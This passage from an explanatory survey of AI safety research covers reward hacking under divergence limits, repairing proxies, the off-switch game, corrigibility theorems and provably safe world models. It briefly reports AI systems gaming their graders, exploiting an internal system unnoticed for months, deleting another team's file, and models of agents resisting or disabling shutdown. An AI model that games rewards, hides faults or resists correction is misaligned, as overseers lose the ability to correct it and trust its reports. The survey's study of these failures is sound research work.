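4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

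Since c can be any number, the score can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. For example, suppose that under the base policy the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, which makes the average error 1.5. The table shows what happens when the new policy raises that chance to 1/√t.

| Smallest error used (t) | Share of answers | Average error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
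|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 10^8 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 | 10^12 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.005 | 10^16 |

In the last row, the average error is 10,000 times its original size, but 99.99% of the answers come from almost the same distribution as before. If true value has a light tail, it can't have improved much. A quantilizer with q = 10% couldn't do this, because its average error is at most ten times the original, or 15. (The last column is a different measure of how far the policy has moved, which turns out to be more useful here.)

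When errors have light tails, a KL limit works better. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing a KL penalty raises true value without limit. Independence matters as much as light tails. In one of their examples, the proxy scores very good and very bad answers correctly but adds noise to the scores of mediocre ones. The proxy is unbiased because the noise averages zero, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers that the noise happened to overrate.

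To find out which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, which suggests light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would wrongly score highly. Using the best string they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. That is a much smaller gain for the amount of divergence than in the table above. But there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, so they couldn't search them all and may have missed larger errors.

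If the tails are light, something else must explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the proxy's errors aren't independent of true value, because whatever makes the proxy overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. They also stress that the bad policies in their proof are only some of the high-scoring policies, and training may produce others.

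Capping the proxy's scores removes the heavy tail, but it can also remove the incentive to avoid the worst outcomes. For example, a trading system whose penalty for losses is capped can get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Does a chi-squared limit do better?

*Chi-squared divergence* (χ²) is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1. Because it uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, a few enormous ratios make it enormous, as in the last column of the table. For a quantilizer it is 1/q − 1, or 9 when q is 10%.

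Laidlaw and colleagues use this measure to guarantee a minimum change in true value. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true value under the base policy. Let u be the rise in the proxy score and v the rise in true value, each in standard deviations under the base policy. They proved that

v ≥ (u − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

This follows from writing the standardised proxy as r times true value plus √(1 − r²) times noise that is uncorrelated with true value. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that changing the policy can raise the average noise by at most √χ². Any rise in the proxy score beyond the most that noise can contribute must therefore come from true value.

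Unlike the one-line guarantee at the start, this theorem allows arbitrarily large errors in situations that rarely arise under the base policy. But the new policy can only do things that the base policy has some chance of doing, because a correlation under the base policy provides no evidence about other behaviour.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound. They consider every possible true objective that has correlation r with the proxy, and calculate the lowest true value that any of them would give the new policy. The result is

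v ≥ ru − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − u²).

The table compares the two bounds for a correlation of 0.8 and a policy that raises the proxy score by one standard deviation.

| χ² | Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both bounds are positive exactly when u² is greater than (1 − r²)χ². The newer bound can guarantee a larger improvement, but only in cases where the older bound already guarantees some improvement.

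The condition also shows how good a proxy has to be before a quantilizer is certain to improve on its base distribution. If proxy scores follow a bell curve under the base distribution, the figures are:

| Fraction q | χ² | Rise in proxy score (u) | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | 0.96 |

So harder selection requires a more accurate proxy. A correlation of 0.81 is hard to achieve when the proxy stands in for something as complicated as human values. With a weaker correlation, this theorem can't rule out that the quantilizer will do harm, though it may do none.

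### Small changes that add up

In tasks with many steps, the effect of a limit depends on what it compares. The usual KL limit compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare visit counts, which also record the situations the system reaches. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They proved that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum true value. The distinction matters for an agent that works for hours, though not for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

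They trained systems on faulty proxies in several simulated tasks. These are some of the true rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
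| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a limit, every system did far worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could move faster. In the glucose task, a KL limit on visit counts reached −48.9, almost as good as the chi-squared limit, so most of the improvement came from counting visits. In the pandemic task, both limits achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

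These results somewhat overstate how well the limits would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each limit that gave the highest true reward. Developers could do that only if they could already measure true value.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by training each system to maximise its reward under the worst objective that has correlation r with the proxy. In tests on the same kinds of task, their systems had better worst-case results than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true objectives at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their main method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

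They still had to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. These are settings of the training method, not measurements of how well the proxy tracks true value. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Both methods use a second neural network to estimate how unusual an action is. The experiments showed that this network had received too little training in the earlier work. As a result, some systems did things that the base policy never did, and the worst-case loss from such actions has no limit. Training the network for longer greatly reduced this problem. But Liu and colleagues leave the affected runs out of their worst-case figures and report their frequency separately, although those runs may matter most for a safety case.

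A variant of the method assumes that true value is a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and commuting time. That excludes many implausible objectives, so the system can be less cautious. The variant did best when the assumption was right, but did worse when true value included features that the designers had left out.

### Stopping before the turn

Engineers can also stop optimising early, using the rule that Karwowski and colleagues based on the angle θ between the proxy's arrow and the true-value arrow. If a policy is moving in a direction φ degrees from the proxy's arrow, that direction is at most θ + φ degrees from the true-value arrow, so true value can't fall while θ + φ is below 90.

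In the earlier example with three actions, θ is about 50 degrees. If the system starts by choosing at random, it first moves straight along the proxy's arrow until it never picks C and picks A 91% of the time. It then has to move along an edge that is 35 degrees from the arrow. Since 50 + 35 = 85, the system can safely continue until it always picks A. If the engineers knew only that θ was at most 60 degrees, they would have to stop at the edge, with a true value of 9.91 instead of 10.

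In the experiments, this rule always prevented the fall in true value, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%. The rule also requires a limit on θ, and finding one requires some prior knowledge of true value.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study best-of-n sampling and similar methods. They examine the *hacking threshold*, the point beyond which more optimisation lowers true value. Their main theorem is that, as n increases, true value either keeps moving in one direction or has exactly one turning point. If so, a developer who finds a peak knows it is the only one.

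They state this for any true value that is bounded and never negative, but the claim needs a further condition. Suppose we rank answers by the proxy, and the true value is 0 for the bottom half, 1 for the next 40%, and 0 for the top 10%. The middle column below shows the average true value of the highest-ranked of n answers. The last column shows the same average if the top 0.1% of answers have a true value of 1 instead.

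| Number of samples n | Top 10% worthless | Top 0.1% worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 45 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

In the last column, true value changes direction twice as the proxy's ranking rises. The theorem does hold for best-of-n sampling if true value changes direction at most once, as in the middle column. That is plausible when a proxy is accurate except at the very top of its ranking, but a developer would have to check.

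Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds the threshold from answers with both proxy and true scores. In one experiment, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. A softer version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, achieved about 10% more true reward than the ordinary version once n reached about 50.

The main limitation, as they acknowledge, is that the method needs true scores. They suggest using a stronger AI model as the judge, but that judge, like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, is only another proxy. To find the peak of true value, somebody would have to score a large sample of answers correctly, including the high-scoring ones most likely to fool a judge.

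## Can correcting the system later make up for an imperfect objective?

Writing a contract poses the same problem as writing an objective. An employer might like a contract that sets the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, which economists call a *complete contingent contract*. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are routinely impossible. Nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't check. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

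Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and shared norms fill them. In one example, a worker earns a fixed amount for every box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot with the same reward for each box would knock the vase over. *Law Informs Code* (2022) notes that courts often fill gaps in contracts with broad standards like "reasonable".

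Norms depend on context, so giving the robot a list of them wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, the vase hardly matters, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems need a way to consult norms outside their own objective, as the worker does.

The worker knows the norm and has a reason to follow it. An AI system might know the norm and still break the vase, much as OpenAI's o3 satisfied the algorithm grading it rather than its users.

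Parties to a contract can also renegotiate when they learn more. Similarly, developers can deploy a system with an imperfect objective and correct it later, if they notice problems in time and the system lets them.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can greatly reduce true value, but also that a changing proxy can lead to the best achievable state. Their method uses each feature's *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much true value rises for each extra unit of resources spent on that feature. At regular intervals, a person builds a new proxy from the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one. The system optimises those two and leaves the others unchanged.

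In the earlier example of a recommendation service with four equally valued features, the lowest feature is always the most sensitive, so each proxy pairs the lowest feature with the highest. If the system finishes optimising each proxy before the next one arrives, it reaches the best state in four rounds:

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
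| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 17 |
| Revenue, diversity | 5.18 | 2 | 5.18 | 6.5 | 18.87 |
| Engagement, well-being | 5.18 | 4.81 | 5.18 | 4.81 | 19.99 |
| Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.18 | 4.81 | 19.99 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A fixed proxy of revenue and engagement lowered true value from 17 to 14.1. A proxy that changed over time raised true value to the maximum of 20, even though the proxy never included more than two features at once.

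The proof relies on the other features staying constant, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. True value never falls, and it stops rising only when the system has used all the resources and every feature is equally sensitive. If returns never increase and costs never decrease as features grow, no state is better than the one where true value stops rising.

Without the condition that other features stay constant, a system might destroy a huge amount of one feature for a tiny gain in another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best worst-case strategy in that case is to switch the system off immediately. They also prove that a system that never wastes resources, though it may reduce unmentioned features, raises true value at first if its proxy contains the most sensitive features. People can keep true value rising by updating the proxy before the world has changed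 too much. In the example, if revenue and engagement rise together, a proxy made of those two raises true value until both reach 5 and lowers it after that.

Neth objects that this method requires people to measure the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. To choose the pairs in the table, someone would have to know the community's well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. They would also need to know how each feature affects true value, and it's hard to hold a feature constant without being able to measure it.

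Comparing two examples of behaviour is easier than measuring every feature. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to repair a proxy:

1. Train a system on the proxy.
2. Ask people to compare recordings of the system with recordings of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
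3. Learn a correction to the proxy that fits their choices, mainly by lowering the scores of behaviour that the proxy overrated.
4. Train the system on the corrected proxy, and repeat.

Once another round of repairs no longer changes the system's policy, that policy is provably at least as good as the reference policy. It has the highest possible score on the repaired proxy, so it scores at least as high as the reference policy. The proxy's scores also match every comparison people made between the two policies, so people must also rank the final policy at least as high.

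The theorem assumes that people never make mistakes, that they compare every relevant pair of recordings, and that training finds the best policy for each proxy. It also assumes that people judge each recording by how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones, which the researchers admit is a strong assumption. The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing.

Another theorem covers a version that explores more widely. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. A hundred times as many rounds would make the average about ten times smaller. However, the theorem assumes that true value is a weighted sum of known features, and the experiments didn't use this version.

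In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a small gardening game, the repaired proxies matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons the researchers allowed. A computer generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people. In the diabetes task, the results eventually got worse when the researchers optimised the repaired proxy for longer than they had during the repair. The method also needs recordings of bad behaviour to learn from, and letting a system behave badly outside a simulator could be disastrous.

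### Stopping in time

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy of optimising a proxy until true value starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. In Neth's two-feature example, a system that started at (3, 3) would stop just after true value peaked at 6.58, close to the best achievable value of 6.64.

This strategy doesn't guarantee any improvement, since true value may fall from the start. It may also be hard to tell when to stop, because the effects of optimisation can be delayed and true value may fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster.

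How much damage a delay can do depends on how fast harm builds up. If a faulty system causes harm at a rate of at most h per hour, and people notice and stop it within d hours, then

total loss ≤ h × d.

This bound holds whatever loopholes the objective has and however hard the system optimises. Suppose a system normally creates 10 units of value an hour, and a fault makes it destroy up to 50 an hour. If a fault occurs at most once every 100 hours and people always fix it within two hours, the system gains at least 980 units and loses at most 100 over those 100 hours. Its gain-loss ratio, measured relative to doing nothing, is at least 9.8. Engineers can sometimes enforce the hourly loss limit h directly, for example by limiting how much a trading system can spend each hour.

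The bound fails if harm is irreversible, because switching off the system doesn't undo what it has already done. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's test needed only a moment, but the effects on that team could have lasted for weeks. The formula still works if h includes all the later consequences of each hour's actions, but h may then be enormous.

The delay d can be very long when the harm is hidden. OpenAI models in training exploited an internal system for over two months before a crash exposed them. At 50 units an hour, two months of hidden harm could destroy 72,000 units, which the system in the example would need 7,200 hours of normal work to create. If inspectors have a constant chance p of noticing a fault each hour, the expected delay is 1/p hours, so the expected loss can be as high as h/p. As the system gets better at hiding its faults, p falls, and h/p grows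 without limit as p approaches zero.

A sudden disaster can do all its damage before anyone can react. If it destroys J units at once, the bound becomes h × d + J, and a faster response reduces only h × d. Deploying many copies can have a similar effect. If 1,000 copies share a fault that makes each one destroy 50 units an hour, they could destroy 100,000 units in two hours.

### Asking before acting

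To prevent irreversible mistakes, people have to correct the system before it acts. A system that asks for help can learn when it is safe to act alone without causing accidents first.

Suppose an AI system operates a crane that will collapse if it lifts too much, but the system doesn't know the limit. An engineer can judge whether any particular load is safe. The system asks about a load only if it is heavier than every load the engineer has approved and lighter than every load the engineer has refused, because it can work out the answer for all other loads.

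If the loads arrive in random order, the system asks about the nth load only if it is the heaviest safe load or the lightest unsafe load so far. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/n. The expected number of questions about T loads is therefore at most

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T).

That is about 20 questions for 10,000 loads and 29 for a million. The system soon makes almost every decision alone, and the crane never collapses.

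This guarantee requires an engineer who is always available and never wrong. It also depends on the order of the loads. If somebody deliberately chose each load to fall between the heaviest approved one and the lightest refused one, the system would have to ask the engineer about each one.

The most important assumption is that weight alone determines whether a load is safe. If wind matters too, the system might lift a load on a windy day because the engineer approved a heavier one on a calm day. It wouldn't ask first, because nothing in its description of the situation would look new. If an answer about one situation can't be applied to any other, though, the system has to ask about every new situation. To guarantee safety with few questions, the system therefore needs a reliable rule for applying old answers to new cases.

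### Will the system allow correction?

Many of these methods assume that people can stop the system. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a system would have an incentive to let them. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what the person wants. It is considering an action whose value to the person, compared with switching the robot off, is X. As before, let G be the expected gain and L the expected loss. The robot can:

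- act without asking, which has an expected value of G − L
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0
- propose the action and let the person decide, which has an expected value of G, because the person approves only if X isn't negative.

Deferring to the person is never worse than the other two options, because neither G nor L can be negative. Its advantage over the better of the two is

G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

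This is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the action might help but might also do harm.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere within a certain range. If Rob would misunderstand Alice's answer more often than the last column shows, booking without asking is the better choice.

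| Range of possible values | G | L | Book now | Ask Alice | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Misunderstandings are one of Neth's two main objections to the off-switch result. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability e, asking has an expected value of (1 − e)G − eL. When G is larger than L, this beats booking immediately only if

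G/L < (1 − e)/e.

So Rob asks Alice only if Rob's estimate of the booking's gain-loss ratio is lower than the odds of understanding her correctly. The more confident a system is that its plan is good, the more reliable its communication with people has to be before it will let them overrule it. If that confidence is mistaken, people may be unable to stop the system just when they most need to.

A system sometimes has good reason to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also show that making a robot more uncertain than it should be strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might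 disable its off switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

Neth also objects that a system may not value information. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes certain ideal decision-makers worse off on average. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information that might mislead it. So can an agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and exact updating is often too hard to compute. Designers who make a system more cautious about worst cases could therefore weaken its reason to accept correction.

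We can't tell from these results how often real systems will resist being switched off. Neth acknowledges that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these models.

### Putting correction above the task

A system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. Such a system is hard to build because its other goals can give it a reason to resist correction or shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when this leaves them worse off.

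Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prevent this by giving the system five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that limit future options.
5. Do the task.

The system maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights that stop it from trading safety for success at the task. Suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest penalty for a harmful side effect is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted sum by 2 × 34 = 68. The system could gain at most 44 from the third objective, 21 from the fourth and 2 from the fifth, a total of 67. It gains nothing from the second, because waiting also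 leaves the switch alone. So the best policy always waits for approval.

For a single decision, the guarantee still holds approximately if the system has learned its objectives imperfectly. The chance that it acts without approval, lies or causes a harmful side effect is at most a constant times the combined error in the learned objectives. The constant is about 11 for the weights above, so a combined error of 0.001 allows a failure rate of up to 1.1%. But the error has to be small in every possible situation, as in the one-line guarantee at the start. If the learned score is far too high in even one situation, the bound could be useless.

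Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can do more harm than good on average, and that a beneficial system can resist correction. To guarantee that a corrigible system is at least as good as doing nothing, Nayebi also assumes that switching it off is harmless on average, and that the person overseeing it does so whenever its action is expected to be worse than stopping. The guarantee therefore relies on the person to recognise harmful plans. Waiting for approval of every action would also make an agent that runs thousands of commands an hour much less useful.

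Nayebi extends the theorem to many decisions, but the conditions are so strict that it covers only very short-sighted systems. Let S be the sum of the five weights, and let γ be how much the next decision counts relative to the present one. When the task score runs from −1 to 1, the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). The margin for side effects is always less than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of S. So γ must be below 1/9, which means each decision must count less than a ninth as much as the one before.

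The theorem's guarantee of a net benefit over many decisions is even weaker. It holds only if the expected task score is at its maximum at every step, and even then it allows no error.

In the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a commenter argued that a system with strictly ordered objectives would in practice consider only the first, unless it was short-sighted. Nayebi replied that the first four objectives concern only the current step, so the system doesn't need to predict the future to satisfy them. The commenter agreed that this works in the model, but thought the hard part would be building a real AI that is short-sighted in the right way.

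Attackers might also change the objectives of a system that started out corrigible. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, someone could build an agent that runs the program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether such agents would misbehave could also determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

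Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, especially if they designed it to be easy to check. Nayebi also argues that checking any agent over a limited number of steps is feasible and recommends repeating such checks regularly. But each check covers only those steps, so an agent that passes could still misbehave on the next one.

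## Can a proof about a model of the world hold in the real world?

To show that an agent's actions are safe, engineers have to predict both the actions and their effects. Predicting the effects requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which anything an AI system suggests takes effect only after a proof shows that it is safe according to such a model.

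Suppose the system controls a small electricity grid, whose frequency should stay near 50 hertz (cycles per second). The design adds three parts:

- The world model describes how the frequency responds to the controller and to changes in demand.
- The *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, such as a frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
- The *verifier* takes the world model, the specification and the controller's policy, and checks a proof that the policy meets the specification in the model.

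If the check fails, the policy never reaches the grid. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI system that came up with it.

Here is such a proof. Let x be the distance of the frequency from 50 hertz. Suppose that each second the controller halves x, and that changes in demand then move the frequency by at most 0.25 hertz. A second later, the distance is at most

0.5x + 0.25.

If x is at most 0.5, this is also at most 0.5, so a grid that starts within its limits always stays within them. The proof covers every pattern of demand within the stated range, so it doesn't depend on predicting when people will use electricity. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for human behaviour in general. The world model lists what people might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check every possibility.

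A proof this simple may not exist for a neural network that controls a real grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann recommends *neural certificates*. An AI system searches for a certificate, which is a mathematical function whose existence would prove that the grid is stable, and a small trusted program checks it. Checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. In the example, the distance x is the certificate.

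Ammann wants to prove, among other kinds of claims, an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose demand moves the frequency by more than 0.25 hertz in at most one second in 100 million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chance of leaving the safe range on any day with the new control system is at most 0.09%. If the frequency leaves that range on at least 0.05% of days with the present system, the new one adds at most 0.04 percentage points to the probability. Proving the claim therefore requires an upper limit on the probability of harm with the new system and a lower limit on the probability without it. By the rule of three, supporting the figure of one in 100 million would take nearly ten years of records without a larger jump. The claim also limits only the harm, so proving a net benefit would require a lower limit on the gains as well.

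Dalrymple and colleagues rate each part of the design by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
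| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 4: automated search for failures | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where engineers at least know how much remains unchecked. The levels of the other parts can vary within one system, so sensors can have a stricter model than people. A level 7 specification would amount to writing down true value, but the grid controller needs only level 3. Unlike a reward, which a system tries to maximise, a specification is a limit to stay within. They require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further, but anything the specification leaves out is still unprotected.

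The proof's conclusion is only as reliable as the figure of 0.25. If demand can move the frequency by 0.3 hertz, a grid at the edge of its range can leave that range within a second, even though every line of the proof is still valid.

### When the model is slightly wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart to Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards. A world model is *exploitable* if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real world. When policies can randomise freely, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their real-world order or gives them all the same value. A system with a perfect objective can therefore still choose the worse of two policies because its model ranks them wrongly.

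Simplified rewards can be free of loopholes when the set of policies is finite. The proof doesn't work for world models, because they consist of probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, and because a policy's value isn't linear in those probabilities.

The paper gives a counterexample with two situations, either of which may come first. The system earns 1 for choosing A in situation 1 or B in situation 2, and otherwise earns nothing. The list contains three policies: one that is always right, one that is always wrong, and one that always chooses A. Under every world model, the policy that is always right ranks first, the one that always chooses A ranks second, and the one that is always wrong ranks last. Since this ranking is correct under every model, there is no useful simplification to find.

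This case is harmless because a faulty model can't mislead anyone about these policies, but it shows that the guarantee for rewards doesn't carry over to models. Nobody has found conditions that would replace it, so an engineer with a finite list has to check each case separately.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

The paper also derives a *safe horizon*, within which a model's errors can cause only small mistakes about which policy is better. It depends on the model's error δ and the *effective horizon* h. The error δ is the largest possible gap between the model's probability and the true probability of any set of next states, after any action in any situation. The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, h = 1/(1 − γ).

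Suppose the system earns between 0 and 1 at each step. A result called the *simulation lemma* then limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its real value. In its tightest form, the limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

An error this large is possible. Suppose the grid earns 1 for every step it runs and has two settings, one safe and one with a 1% chance of a permanent blackout at each step. If the two settings are swapped in the model, the system picks the risky one.

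| Effective horizon | Value of safe setting | Value of risky setting | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 9% |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 50% |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 91 | 91% |

The safe horizon H is the value of h at which B reaches the largest mistake the designers will tolerate. If they tolerate a mistake worth one step's maximum reward, H = 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon |
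|---|---|
| 0.01% | 101 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps |
| 4% | 6 steps |
| 25% | 3 steps |

Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about 100 times as accurate. Up to the horizon, each policy's real value differs from its value in the model by at most one unit. By the same argument as the one-line guarantee, the policy that looks best in the model is at most two units worse than the policy that is actually best.

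This is a worst case, and errors matter less in some tasks. In the earlier proof about the grid, the controller halves every deviation, so old disturbances fade and the guarantee holds forever. Finding δ is the harder problem, because it is the largest error in any situation, including those nobody has tested. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early work on how to learn models whose error can be measured.

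*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey citing 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, partly because errors in observation, memory or execution can also cause unsafe decisions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that a model can learn from ordinary driving that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety case has to establish what effect worse visibility would have, which this correlation alone doesn't show. The same problem arises whenever a controller takes an action that isn't in the data.

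Dalrymple and colleagues suggest relying on a model for only a limited time. If the model has at most a probability p of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The system would therefore run for a fixed period, then switch to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps are as risky as one of 1,000 unless somebody finds and corrects the model's errors in between.

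### Proofs that allow for doubt about the model

Engineers who aren't sure of a model can prove their claim for a whole set of models. The grid proof already does this for every pattern of demand up to 0.25 hertz. Widening the range to 0.3 hertz would make the guarantee safer, but the proof would no longer hold for the present controller. The engineers would need a controller that removes 60% of each deviation instead of half.

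A set of models doesn't distinguish far-fetched models from likely ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes plausibility into account. It assumes that one of many theories of the world is right, but that we don't know which. Using the highest risk estimate from any of these theories ensures that the true risk is never underestimated. But a large collection of theories nearly always includes one that predicts disaster, so the method drops theories that no longer fit the evidence.

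Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which the data then raise or lower to give its *posterior* probability. The method keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more plausible ones. Suppose there are four theories about a new setting for the grid:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of a blackout | Kept if α is at most |
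|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8% | 5% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2% | 60% | 0.02 |

The limit on harm is the worst prediction among the theories kept. It is 0.5% when α is 0.2, and 60% when α is 0.01. To guarantee that the limit holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − f, α must be less than f times the true theory's prior. The proof is short:

1. The true theory produced the data, so the data tend to favour it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below f times its prior is at most f.
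2. The method drops a theory only if its posterior is below α.
3. Since α is less than f times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set with a probability of at least 1 − f. The worst prediction in the set is then at least as high as the true risk.

If the four theories have equal priors and the engineers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0125. The method then keeps all four theories and puts the risk at up to 60%, although the average of their predictions, weighted by plausibility, is only 1.8%.

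The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. For a complicated world, that prior may be tiny. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and each bit halves its prior, α must be below about 4 × 10^−32 for 95% confidence. The method would then need overwhelming evidence against a theory that predicts disaster before dropping it.

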